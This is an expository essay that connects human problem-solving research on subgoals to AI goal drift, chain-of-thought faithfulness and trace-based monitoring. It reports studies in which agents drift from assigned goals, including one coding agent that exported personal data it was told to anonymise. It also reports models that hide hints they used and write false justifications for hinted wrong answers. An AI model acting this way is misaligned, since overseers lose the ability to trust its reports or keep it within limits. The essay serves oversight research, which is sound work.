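In the three-disc Tower of Hanoi, the tower starts on spindle A and has to end up on C. The large disc must reach C first because it goes at the bottom. It can't move until the other two discs are out of the way on B. The medium disc can't go to B until the small disc is off it, and the small disc has to go to C to leave B free. The solver therefore has four goals before touching a disc:

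```
Build the tower on C
  Move the large disc to C       (the other two are on top of it)
    Move the medium disc to B    (the small one is on top of it)
      Move the small disc to C   (possible now)
```

The solver carries out the newest goal, crosses it off and returns to the one before it. Once the small disc is on C, the medium disc can go to B. The large disc can't move to C while the small disc is there, so the solver adds a goal to move the small disc. The table lists the reason for each move and how many subgoals the solver has to add first.

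| Move | Reason | New subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Small to C | So that the medium disc can go to B, so that the large disc can go to C | 3 |
| 2. Medium to B | So that the large disc can go to C | 0 |
| 3. Small to B | So that the large disc can go to C | 1 |
| 4. Large to C | To start the tower on C | 0 |
| 5. Small to A | So that the medium disc can go to C | 2 |
| 6. Medium to C | To continue the tower | 0 |
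| 7. Small to C | To finish the tower | 1 |

The third move takes a disc off the goal spindle, but the stack shows why it is right.

However, a solver can make the same seven moves without any subgoals by following two rules: never move the same disc twice in a row, and never return the small disc to the spindle it has just left. If the small disc goes to C first, these rules determine the other six moves. If it goes to B first, the tower ends up on B instead. An observer who sees only the moves therefore can't tell whether the solver is using a stack of subgoals.

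The solver's pauses may help show whether they are setting subgoals or following the two rules. *Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) describes a study in which the time people took over a move in this puzzle was strongly correlated with the number of subgoals they had to set first. Someone following the rules would have no obvious reason to pause longer before the fifth move than before the third.

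### Learning to use subgoals

In 1979 Yuichiro Anzai and Herbert Simon published a study of one woman who worked on the five-disc puzzle for about 90 minutes without instruction. They concluded that she used four strategies in turn. She began with rules much like the two above, then started naming intermediate goals, such as getting the second-largest disc to B. Next she derived each goal from the one before, as in a goal stack. Finally she thought in terms of moving whole pyramids of discs. With three discs, numbered from the smallest, she said that disc 3 had to go to C, and "for that, 2 will have to go to B", and for that, disc 1 would go to C.

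In *Rule Acquisition Events in the Discovery of Problem Solving Strategies*, VanLehn (1989) reanalysed a solver's transcript line by line. After giving up on her first attempt, she solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi three times with exactly the same moves, so her learning showed only in what she said. A solver's goals can therefore change substantially while their actions stay the same.

Her words were also an incomplete record. She mentioned far fewer goals than if she had recited the whole stack at each move, and those she did mention were not simply the new ones. Nearly all her extra talk came at moves 1, 5, 9 and so on. VanLehn suggests that she made the three moves in between by following simple rules, so she had to think only at every fourth move. His analysis fits 96% of her moves and stated goals, but he wrote several of its rules to fit this one transcript and calls his measure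 of fit ad hoc.

After she first solved the puzzle with five discs, she set it up with one disc, then two, three and four. The instructions asked her to move the five discs and also to find a good procedure, and the smaller puzzles led her to one. An observer who didn't know she had been asked for a procedure might have concluded that she had drifted from her goal.

Subgoals are less visible in some other puzzles. Greeno's river-crossing solvers, for example, worked forward in short runs without building a stack of subgoals. Anderson attributes such results to the puzzles, because in some of them few moves have conditions that require a subgoal. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because psychologists can count subgoals as evidence of means-ends analysis and still attribute their absence to the puzzle.

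### Subgoals in the Game of 24

The large Game of 24 experiment in *Scaling up the think-aloud method* roughly measures how often people mention subgoals and whether they help. Only 445 of the 4,947 trials (9.0%) contained a subgoal, and 58% of players never set one. Most subgoals were products, such as trying to make 3 and 8. Only four pairs of whole numbers multiply to 24, which may make products easier to aim for than sums. Many others were single numbers, as when a player wondered about making 12 without saying what to combine it with.

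Players solved 65% of the trials in which they set one subgoal and 53% of those in which they set none. When they set more than one, they solved 47%, which was not significantly different from the rate with none. The researchers suggest that setting one subgoal helps, and that setting several may be a sign that the first one failed.

They add in a footnote that these patterns were weaker or not significant when DeepSeek V3 or Llama 4 Maverick coded the transcripts instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other two models made many more coding errors, which could have hidden a real pattern. But Claude was given the player's submitted answer along with the transcript, and may have been more likely to code a vague remark as a subgoal when the player went on to succeed. Some problems may also both suggest a subgoal and be easy to solve, in which case the subgoal may not have caused the success.

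Researchers have paid less attention to goals in models. Li and colleagues reviewed 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models and found that few studied goal management, meaning how a solver sets, maintains and adjusts goals. Only 9% examined working backwards from the answer. In Gandhi and colleagues' training experiment, one small model set fewer subgoals even as it got better at a similar number game, so writing few subgoals is not necessarily a bad sign in a model either.

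### Goal drift and its lookalikes

Goal drift occurs when an AI system gradually replaces its assigned goal with another that does not serve it. One form that worries safety researchers is intrinsification, in which the system adopts a means to its goal, such as making money, as a permanent goal. But several other phenomena can produce much the same behavior.

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to fix a failing test, and an hour later the agent is rewriting the entire module. The table gives five possible explanations and a way to check each one.

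| Explanation | What happened | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Goal drift | The agent tidied one function to find the bug, then tidied others to match, and no longer runs the test | Make the test pass some other way. The agent keeps rewriting |
| Long but useful subgoal | The bug is in code that the whole module depends on, and no smaller fix works | Make the test pass some other way. The agent stops |
| Openly revised plan | A small fix broke other tests, so the agent told the user and proposed a rewrite | Look for the message, the reason and the user's reply |
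| Forgotten constraint | The user said to leave the other functions alone, but that instruction is no longer in the agent's context. The agent is still trying to pass the test | See what text the agent received, then restore the instruction |
| Aim present from the start | Training gave the agent a tendency to rewrite old code, which it never mentioned | Start a new run with a bug that needs a one-line fix. The agent soon begins rewriting again |

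The first check does not distinguish drift from an aim that was there all along, because the agent would keep rewriting in both cases. An observer also needs to know how the agent behaves at the start of the run to tell whether it changed. A reminder might bring either a drifting agent or a forgetful one back to its task, so the fourth check begins with the text the agent received. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that software for compressing an agent's context can silently erase parts of it.

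Announcing a new plan doesn't make it acceptable. If the user had forbidden a rewrite, the agent would still be disobeying. But the overseer could read the announcement and respond, without having to infer a change of goal from the structure of the reasoning.

### Pressure and subgoals in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift by having language-model agents manage a portfolio in a simulated stock market. Each agent had to either maximise profit or minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, and the researchers set up the market so that the two goals conflicted. In the first test, the agents traded for 30 simulated quarters while receiving news and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no direct instruction to change goals.

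The main score is the share of available money an agent put into stocks that fit its goal in a run without pressure, minus the share it put into them under pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score would be 0.2. With a prompt that only stated the goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. They drifted much less when the prompt told them to pursue only their assigned goal and ignore the other one.

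The second test is closer to a goal stack. The agent's main goal was to reduce emissions, but it first had to pursue profit as a means to that end. When it met a condition, such as a certain fund size, it had to notice this, drop the subgoal and return to the main goal. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters after it. They also measured whether the agent sold the high-emission stocks it had bought earlier.

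GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested new money correctly in all 240 runs, and in the hardest conditions it fell only slightly short in selling old stocks. In general, the models drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones. In goal-stack terms, they returned to the main goal but did not undo what they had done for the subgoal.

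Length alone explains little of this. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, the models drifted much less in nearly every case. When they replaced the agents' own messages and tool calls with random strings, the models drifted more as these examples accumulated. They conclude that the agents were mainly copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, much as a looping model copies its earlier text. They call the evidence suggestive because most supporting correlations were not statistically significant. *The Horizon Gap* describes a similar result from a simulated vending-machine business, where some runs of every model collapsed, with no clear link to how full the model's context was.

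### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models resist this kind of pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the trading test with 2025 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given a strongly worded profit goal and 30 steps of pressure, these models showed almost no drift. The drift score in this study depends on what the agent holds at each step, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero.

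The models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them the history of a GPT-4o mini run and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it.

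A similar gap appeared after a long subgoal phase. Most models recognised that the main goal applied again and invested new money accordingly, but kept the stocks they already held. An overseer who read only their stated goals would have thought they had fully returned to the main goal.

Some of the measured drift may have been misunderstanding, since an agent that misreads its instructions gets the same score as one that drifts from them. An earlier version of the prompt didn't state clearly that the budget included stocks the agent already held. When Menon and colleagues made this explicit, GPT-5 mini went from incomplete compliance to following the goal perfectly, and most of the other models improved slightly or stayed the same.

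Another test used a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while patients died and administrators objected. Drift was the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. Most models kept to the assigned rule for 45 steps, and most recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The choices are simpler than in the stock market setting, which may explain the better results. Resisting drift is only good if the goal is good, since an agent that scored perfectly here would make very sick people wait because they were uninsured.

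### Coding agents under pressure

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in software in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. In each run, an agent completed 12 coding tasks under a written constraint that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. Pressure to violate the constraint came from comments in the code, which ranged from a colleague's casual suggestion to a warning about regulators. After each task, a program checked the code for signs of a violation. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, with ten runs for each condition.

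The agents mostly drifted towards security and privacy. When the constraint favoured speed and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini did not violate the constraint at first but violated it in every run by the ninth task. When the constraint favoured security and the comments argued for speed, it drifted little. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy, and under pressure it exported personal records that the constraint required it to anonymise.

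Saebo and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to values the models already held, which makes these cases similar to those where the aim was there from the start, except that here it usually emerged only under pressure. GPT-5 mini almost never violated a constraint requiring it to export raw user data until it saw comments in favor of privacy, and then it did so nearly every time. Some agents may also have treated the comments as new instructions. A comment about auditors banning a practice is a fairly good reason to stop and ask the user, though not to ignore the constraint.

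The researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash look for violations that the agents had clearly intended. Its results matched the program's for GPT-5 mini's move towards security. But where the constraint favoured convenience over security and there was no pressure, the program found a rising number of violations that Gemini did not classify as intentional. Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may have failed to follow the constraint, which would make these cases errors rather than a change of goal.

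### Could a graph of goals reveal drift?

The Tower of Hanoi table suggests a way to detect drift. An overseer could draw a goal-link graph, connecting each step to the goal it serves and each goal to the one above it, and look for steps with no path to the assigned goal. The argument for this method has three premises:

1. The solver writes down its goals.
2. An observer can recover the links from each step to the goal it serves.
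3. A broken link means that the solver has drifted.

Evidence from people casts doubt on the first premise. Anzai and Simon's participant left many goals unspoken, and 91% of the Game of 24 trials contained no subgoal. Models may also leave reasoning unwritten. In the premise's favour, Arike and colleagues asked agents at the end of each run what their goal was, and the models that drifted most also named the wrong goal most often. But answering a direct question differs from mentioning a goal while working, and Menon and colleagues' agents often named the right goal without following it.

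The second premise depends heavily on who draws the links. A generous observer can link nearly any step to nearly any goal. Renaming a variable could make a bug easier to find, and so could rewriting the module. Someone who knows the assigned goal will be tempted to fill in a missing link, as VanLehn had to do for part of Cathy's river crossing. The agent may also state a false link. If it says the test requires a rewrite, an overseer can't verify that from the trace alone, because it depends on the code.

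Even with a perfect graph, a broken link could have an innocent cause. The solver may be exploring, may have skipped an obvious reason, or may have lost an instruction. The solver can also drift without breaking any links. The coding agent might tidy one function to find the bug, tidy a second to match the first, and tidy a third to match the second. Each step has a reason that traces back to the failing test, but the later steps do nothing to fix it.

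Drift through inaction is even harder to detect with this method, because an agent that keeps its old stocks takes no step that an overseer could find disconnected from its goal. To catch it, the overseer would have to work out what the assigned goal requires and check whether anything is missing. This is easy in the trading simulation, where the agent is instructed to sell, but for an open-ended task the overseer would have to know much of the solution in advance.

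Researchers have tried the more direct approach of having a second model watch for drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. In one of its examples, an agent identifies the actress it needs in its first search but runs three more searches about the same film. This is closer to a stall than to drift, since the agent hasn't adopted a different goal. In an example that fits the definition better, an agent that checks answers keeps rejecting correct ones, so its own goal of accepting nothing doubtful interferes with finishing the task.

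The supervising model quickly judges at each update whether to intervene and, if so, writes an instruction to the agent. After training, it raised performance by 6.66 points across seven sets of questions, with an average of 0.93 interventions per task. Without this training, it raised performance by only 1.84 points. In a team of five agents, the untrained supervisor made results worse, while the trained one improved them by 5.34 points.

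The supervisor could produce these gains without recognising drift. During training, Shen and colleagues compared results with and without an intervention, and trained the supervisor to prioritise moments when intervening changed the result most, for better or worse. Suppose an agent would succeed 40% of the time if left alone, 70% after one instruction and 10% after another. Both instructions change the success rate by 30 points, so the moment gets a high priority whether or not the agent has drifted. The supervisor also learned which instructions improved results, and these could include hints to an agent that was stuck but hadn't drifted.

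None of these four studies tested a goal-link graph as a drift detector. The two trading studies scored investments, the coding study searched for patterns in code, and Shen and colleagues relied on a model's judgement. Saebo and colleagues' coding runs would be a good place to start, because a program can mark the first violation in each. Researchers could draw graphs from the text before that point, without knowing how the run ended, and check whether broken links were more common there than at the same stage of runs with no violation. They would also need runs containing each of the four lookalikes, because a detector that flagged every long detour would catch a lot of drift but couldn't distinguish it from the lookalikes.

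## Whether the written search decides the answer

Search trees, loop detectors and goal-link graphs all describe what a solver wrote or said. To learn from them how the solver reached its answer, an observer has to accept three premises:

1. The trace records the steps the solver took. This fails for a student who does most of the algebra mentally and writes down a few lines of it.
2. Those steps led to the answer. This fails for a student who copies the answer from a neighbour and then writes out a sound derivation.
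3. Both of these stay true after more training and on new kinds of task. This fails for a student who shows all the working at first and stops once the exercises become routine.

### What people can report

Under the influence of behaviourism, psychologists had come to distrust what people say about their own thinking, which was a problem for a theory built on think-aloud protocols. Ericsson and Simon (1980) answered in *Verbal Reports as Data* that spoken remarks are data of the same kind as response times or eye movements. They did not assume that the remarks are accurate, and held that a psychologist has to explain how the person came to make them, just as a physicist who weighs something needs a theory of the balance.

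Ericsson and Simon argue that people who think aloud say what they are attending to in short-term memory. Someone playing the Game of 24 who says "9 times 4 is 36" may be repeating words already in mind. Someone who pictures the boat in the river puzzle has to translate the picture into words, but adds nothing to it. Someone told to give a reason for every move has to look for information they might not have needed to solve the puzzle. They argue that only this last task changes the thinking, so people should speak their thoughts as they occur and not explain them.

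Questions asked afterwards are riskier because memories of a particular attempt fade, and a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" invites people to construct a plausible account. Ericsson and Simon give the example of asking people whether they used subgoals. A plain yes is weak evidence, since people could say it without remembering any. It is much stronger evidence if they describe a specific subgoal that fits the problem and the other data.

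Nisbett and Wilson made the best-known case against self-reports three years earlier, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Their main example from problem solving is an experiment Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds.

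When people were asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Before giving the real hint, Maier had shown some people a useless one, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

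Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would. These explanations are right when the real cause is also the obvious one. The evidence on problem solving is thin, as Nisbett and Wilson admit, because Maier used only one type of problem and spatial reasoning may be unusually hard to put into words.

Ericsson and Simon reply that inaccurate reports arise when researchers ask for information that people never attended to and so have to infer. This is a reasonable defence of reports of steps, but it doesn't extend to many reports of causes. Maier's participants could truthfully have said that they were now thinking of a pendulum, but they couldn't say why it had come to mind. Newell and Simon's method doesn't require them to, because the analyst infers the heuristics.

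Speaking might also change the search. In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies that compared people who spoke while they worked with people who worked silently. Simply thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy on average, though it may have lowered accuracy on some tasks. It also slowed people down, as it did in the Game of 24. Asking people to describe or explain what they were doing changed their performance, usually for the better.

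Practice is probably a bigger problem for protocols than speech is. Ericsson and Simon note that mental processes tend to become automatic with repetition, which leaves few or no intermediate steps to report. A person may therefore give a full record on the first day and a nearly empty one after a week of practice.

### A record that is also working memory

A person's speech is a by-product of thinking, and the thinking continues if the person falls silent. A language model's trace, by contrast, becomes part of its input, so each new token depends on the question and all the text so far. The model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a long calculation in which every step needs the previous result has to pass through the text. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that written steps extend what such a network can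 compute, especially on problems that have to be solved in sequence.

A model's written reasoning is more like long multiplication on paper than like thinking aloud. The paper records the calculation and also holds the partial results, so changing a digit halfway down would change the answer. For long calculations, we therefore have more reason to think that written steps decide a model's answer than that spoken steps decide a person's.

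When someone does arithmetic on paper, the written work doesn't show why they chose to multiply two particular numbers, and it may include sums that played no part in the result. A model's trace can likewise omit the reason for a step and include steps that didn't affect the answer.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In April 2025 Anthropic published an experiment much like Maier's. The company gave its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and another hid the answer in fake metadata. When the models used a hint, Claude's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For a more troubling class of hints, which included a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

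The traces that left out the hint were, on average, substantially longer than those that mentioned it. A long, elaborate trace therefore does not guarantee that its reasoning decided the answer.

The figures are close to Maier's "slightly less than a third", but Maier questioned people directly, whereas nobody asked the models to list their influences. A person who followed Ericsson and Simon's instructions wouldn't list them either. Silent use of a correct hint is also hard to identify, because a model that fails a question once may solve it unaided on the next attempt.

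Giving false reasons is more serious than leaving reasons out. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they admitted using the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote an argument that the wrong answer was right.

In a search graph, such an argument would look like an ordinary branch that ends in a solution. The graph might still show that something was wrong. In one example, the model reasons towards the correct option and then abruptly switches to the hinted one without justification. Waterman and Newell's program, which looked for a source for every piece of knowledge, would find none for the switch. But models also leave legitimate steps out of their written reasoning, so a missing source is only a reason to look more closely.

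Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios were contrived and that the questions were too easy to require a trace. The models are also old, and newer work gives no single figure to replace 25% and 39%. Xin cites two studies from 2026. In Young's study of 12 open-weight reasoning models, training method and model family were better predictors than size of whether a model acknowledged a hint. Hase and Potts found that larger models were not more faithful by default.

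The result also depends on what researchers mean by faithfulness. Some change the text of the trace, while others make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step, and both then check whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that the two kinds of faithfulness are related but asymmetric, and warns that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve it on another.

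### Changing a step in the middle

Hint experiments look for causes that the trace omits. To find out whether the steps it does contain have any effect, researchers can change one and let the model continue. Xin did this with a task in which the correct result of every step is known. Four letters start in four boxes, and the model writes their new order after each swap. In this example, the researcher replaces the result of the second swap with a wrong one:

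| Step | Correct trace | Edited trace |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| 1. Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| 2. Swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | **D C A B** |
| 3. Swap boxes 3 and 4 | B C D A | D C B A |
| 4. Swap boxes 1 and 4 | A C D B | A C B D |

A model that relies on the written step will answer A C B D. One that tracks the boxes internally could ignore the edit and answer A C D B.

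The answer followed the edit 16% to 18% of the time in the smallest Qwen3 models (0.6 billion parameters) and 97% to 100% of the time in the largest (14 billion). Small models may fail to follow an edit because they can't do the task, but even on problems where their own steps had been correct before the edit, the smallest models followed it only 39% to 44% of the time. No model returned to the correct sequence in more than 6% of runs.

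Xin also asked for answers without any written steps. With two swaps, the best model was right 58% of the time. With four or more swaps, the capable models needed the written steps, since without them they did no better than picking one of the 24 possible orders at random.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, seem to have found the opposite. They altered the traces of nine open-weight reasoning models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. The seven kinds of change included a false mathematical fact, a wrong step, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued its own altered trace eight times. In most conditions, nearly all problems still produced a correct answer in at least five of the eight continuations. Early changes did more damage, and the smallest model recovered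 least well.

The tasks and how freely the models could respond probably explain much of the difference. Xin's models copied a fixed format that left no room to express doubt, and the Qwen3 models that had a thinking mode ran with it switched off. The false arrangement also looked exactly like a true one. von Recum and colleagues used problems that every model had already solved, and their models could respond at any length. After a paragraph about slavery appeared in a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote that the paragraph was off topic and returned to the problem. Running Xin's task with thinking switched on would help separate these explanations.

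Recovery doesn't mean that the written steps have no effect. A model can get the right answer because it never used the altered step, or because it noticed the error and repaired it. What it writes next helps to tell these apart:

| After a false step | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The answer follows from the false step | The model used the step without correcting it |
| The model objects, recalculates and gets the right answer | The model read the step and repaired it |
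| The model gets the right answer without a visible repair | The step did not matter, or the model repaired it internally |
| The model gives an unrelated wrong answer | The change disrupted the reasoning, and the step's original role is unclear |

von Recum and colleagues found many signs of repair. Expressions of doubt normally made up 15.3% of sentences. They rose sharply after most kinds of change and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers themselves added "Wait" after a change, recovery on logic problems usually improved by a few points, and by 20.5 points when they had inserted unrelated reasoning near the start. The word can therefore affect what a model does next, even though counting it is a poor measure of backtracking.

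The most surprising result came when the researchers had another model reword the trace while keeping its content. This lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. The new wording contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Three of them wrote about 60% less than before, although two others wrote far more. The search graphs of the original and reworded traces should be almost identical, since the states and operators are the same, so the graph leaves out something that affects how the model continues.

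The trace also can't make up for a weak solver. When the smallest model took over from QwQ-32B 30% of the way through, it solved 67.1% of problems, barely more than the 65.3% it solved from its own traces. QwQ-32B solved 97.1% when it took over from the smallest model.

### Traces that are needed and traces that decorate

A trace that a model needs for a hard calculation should be interpreted differently from one written alongside an answer the model could have given without it. The same model can write both kinds. Xin's largest model could often do two swaps without writing anything, but needed to write out four. This may also help explain why Lanham and colleagues, whom Xin cites, found in 2023 that larger models depended less on their traces on many tasks. As models improve, they can do more tasks without a trace, but they still need one for harder tasks.

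A simple first test is to ask the model for the answer alone, without a written trace. If accuracy falls to chance, the trace helps produce the answer. If accuracy stays the same, the trace may have no effect, although the model could still have used it when it wrote one. The test has to be repeated for each model and type of task, because a later model may not need a trace for a problem that requires one today.

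Even a necessary trace can contain unnecessary branches. In four-in-a-row, deleting whole branches often changed the move, but deleting only the deeper lines of those branches had little effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that people drop deliberation that doesn't help them decide because thinking takes effort, and that models have had little pressure to do the same. In the Game of 24 trace with four attempts, the final answer uses only the last three operators. The abandoned attempts might have steered the model towards 9 × 4 by ruling out other moves, or they might have made no difference. A researcher could test this by deleting them and seeing whether the model tries them again.

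A structural reading should therefore trust some parts of a search graph more than others. When the model can't do a calculation without writing, the states and operators leading to the answer probably helped produce it. The graph is much weaker evidence of why the model chose one branch over another, because the model may make that choice in the computation between one word and the next, which the text doesn't show. On an easy question, the written search may have played no part in producing the answer, even if it is tidy and leads straight to it.

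### How much control models have over their traces

A trace would be less trustworthy if the model could reshape it at will. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, reports a test of this ability in 13 reasoning models. The researchers gave the models ordinary benchmark problems with an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase or avoiding a certain word. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. According to the study's paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided the word "chromosome" only 5% of the time when reasoning about genetics.

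The models often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction, and then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control over their traces, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning of one small model, a version of OLMo-3. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their control only slightly.

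This is good evidence that today's models don't routinely edit their reasoning to suit a reader, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is complete. Maier's participants left out the moving cord without trying to hide it, and a model can likewise leave out a hint even if it can't disguise its trace. As OpenAI acknowledges, following a user's instruction is also only a proxy for what a model might do to pursue its own aim.

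No one yet knows why models have so little control over their reasoning traces, or whether this will change. In a comment on a post by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues about the study, one of the researchers guesses that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more control than later Claude models partly because its training may have put direct pressure on the text of its traces. OpenAI says it will not apply such pressure to its leading reasoning models, and it plans to report their control over their traces with each release.

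Other kinds of training have mixed effects on faithfulness. In Xin's task, further training after the initial stage made almost no difference to how closely Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters followed their written steps. Anthropic trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, hoping it would rely more on its traces and so mention hints more often. The rate at which it mentioned hints initially rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but then levelled off at 28% and 20%. Models rewarded for following wrong hints almost never mentioned in their traces that they had done so. Finding that one model's traces are faithful is therefore weak evidence that its successor's will be, much as a beginner's protocol is a poor guide to what an expert will report.

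### Summaries in place of traces

Outsiders often can't examine the trace. According to Anthropic's documentation as of July 2026, users see a summary of the reasoning, "never the raw chain of thought", and many models return no reasoning text unless the user asks for it. An October 2025 version says that summaries keep the key ideas and help prevent misuse. Because of such summaries, Chen and colleagues could draw search trees for only about half of their models.

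An accurate summary can still be useless for drawing a search graph. The Game of 24 trace with four attempts could become "After trying 4 × 6 and 9 × 2, I found that 9 × 4 ÷ 2 + 6 = 24." This keeps the key ideas but doesn't show the order of the attempts or that the solver tried 4 × 6 twice. A loop detector needs that repetition, which is one of the first things a good summary removes.

Summaries can also distort comparisons between models. If any of the text in Luo and colleagues' comparison of Claude and GPT models came from such summaries, the differences in tree width would partly reflect how each company summarises. Anthropic charges for all of the hidden reasoning tokens, so customers can still learn roughly how long the reasoning was, but they can't tell from its length alone whether it contained a loop.

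A company could extract search graphs from the full traces and publish the graphs without the text. Outsiders would then know how often a model returned to an earlier state, if they trusted how the company coded the traces. They still couldn't test whether those returns affected the answer, because that requires editing the original trace and letting the model continue from the edited version.

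## How well structural signs warn an overseer

An overseer who can see the full trace still has to decide when to step in. A structural sign would help only if it appeared before the model answered. It would also have to give better warning than signs that are easier to compute, such as the number of tokens so far, and lead to an action that does more good than harm. The main studies of structure have mostly tested how well it predicts wrong answers in finished traces, compared with trace length.

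### Predicting wrong answers from a tree

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, asked whether the shape of a trace reveals that its answer is wrong. Their program builds a tree in five stages, with a language model, DeepSeek-V3, doing most of the reading:

1. The language model condenses the trace into a numbered sketch of its main steps.
2. The program cuts the trace into pieces at phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me verify".
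3. The language model matches each piece to one or more steps in the sketch.
4. It labels each piece as continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying, relative to the piece before.
5. The program adds the pieces to the tree in order. A piece that reaches a later step than the previous piece goes below it. Any other piece starts a new branch from an earlier point.

For example, if a model works through steps 1, 2 and 3 and then returns to step 2, the fourth piece of its reasoning becomes a second branch below step 1.

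The researchers then trained a graph neural network, a program that learns from nodes and links, to tell the trees of correct answers from those of wrong ones. They used five reasoning models and four sets of problems. For each model and problem set, they collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong responses, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows how often the predictions were right, averaged over the five models.

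| Problems | Length only | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.1% | 78.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 65.0% | 69.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 80.6% | 81.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 60.0% | 72.5% |

The tree always did better, but on programming problems an overseer would lose almost nothing by counting tokens instead.

Jiang and colleagues also looked for the parts of the trees that most influenced the network when an answer was wrong. Some wrong traces had many branches from a single point or many pieces devoted to one step. Others reached a late step with hardly any branching, or skipped several steps. Because too few branches can be as bad a sign as too many, an alarm can't just count them.

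### Predicting wrong answers from a graph

A tree can't show a step that draws on several earlier ones, so *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs instead, built with a method called CoT2Graph. A simple parser cuts the trace into steps at words such as "However" and "Therefore". For every pair of steps, a small language model then classifies how the earlier one relates to the later one, for example as a premise, background knowledge or a restatement. The model also scores the strength of each link from 0 to 10. Finally, the program merges steps that repeat each other, which can create cycles in the graph.

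The network that predicts correctness sees the positions of the steps and the links between them, but none of the text. Banfi and colleagues tested it on GPQA with traces from three small open models:

| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | Tree | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

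The order is the same for all three models, but the graph's lead over the tree is at most 2.5 points. For the first model, accuracy varied by about 2.3 points for the graph and 2.8 for the tree across different divisions of the data into training and test traces. The absolute figures may also make the method look better than it is, because the test traces were not evenly split between right and wrong answers. If seven in ten had the same outcome, always guessing that outcome would score 70%. On macro F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, the graph scored only 62.0 out of 100 for the first model.

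In correct traces, the network relied most on the first fifth to quarter of the steps, which mainly set out the problem and planned the work. In wrong traces, it relied more on middle steps that combined many earlier threads. Banfi and colleagues caution that these patterns explain the network's predictions and don't show that the middle steps caused the errors.

They also tried to classify individual steps. The network recognised 66.5% of redundant steps but only 7.9% of steps that contained a factual or logical error. This makes sense because repetition is a relation between steps, while an error is usually inside one. The graph can look the same whether a model writes that 9 times 4 is 32 or 36. Faulty steps were more likely than correct ones to come before the steps they depended on, but the rates differed by only about seven percentage points.

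### Why these methods don't yet give early warning

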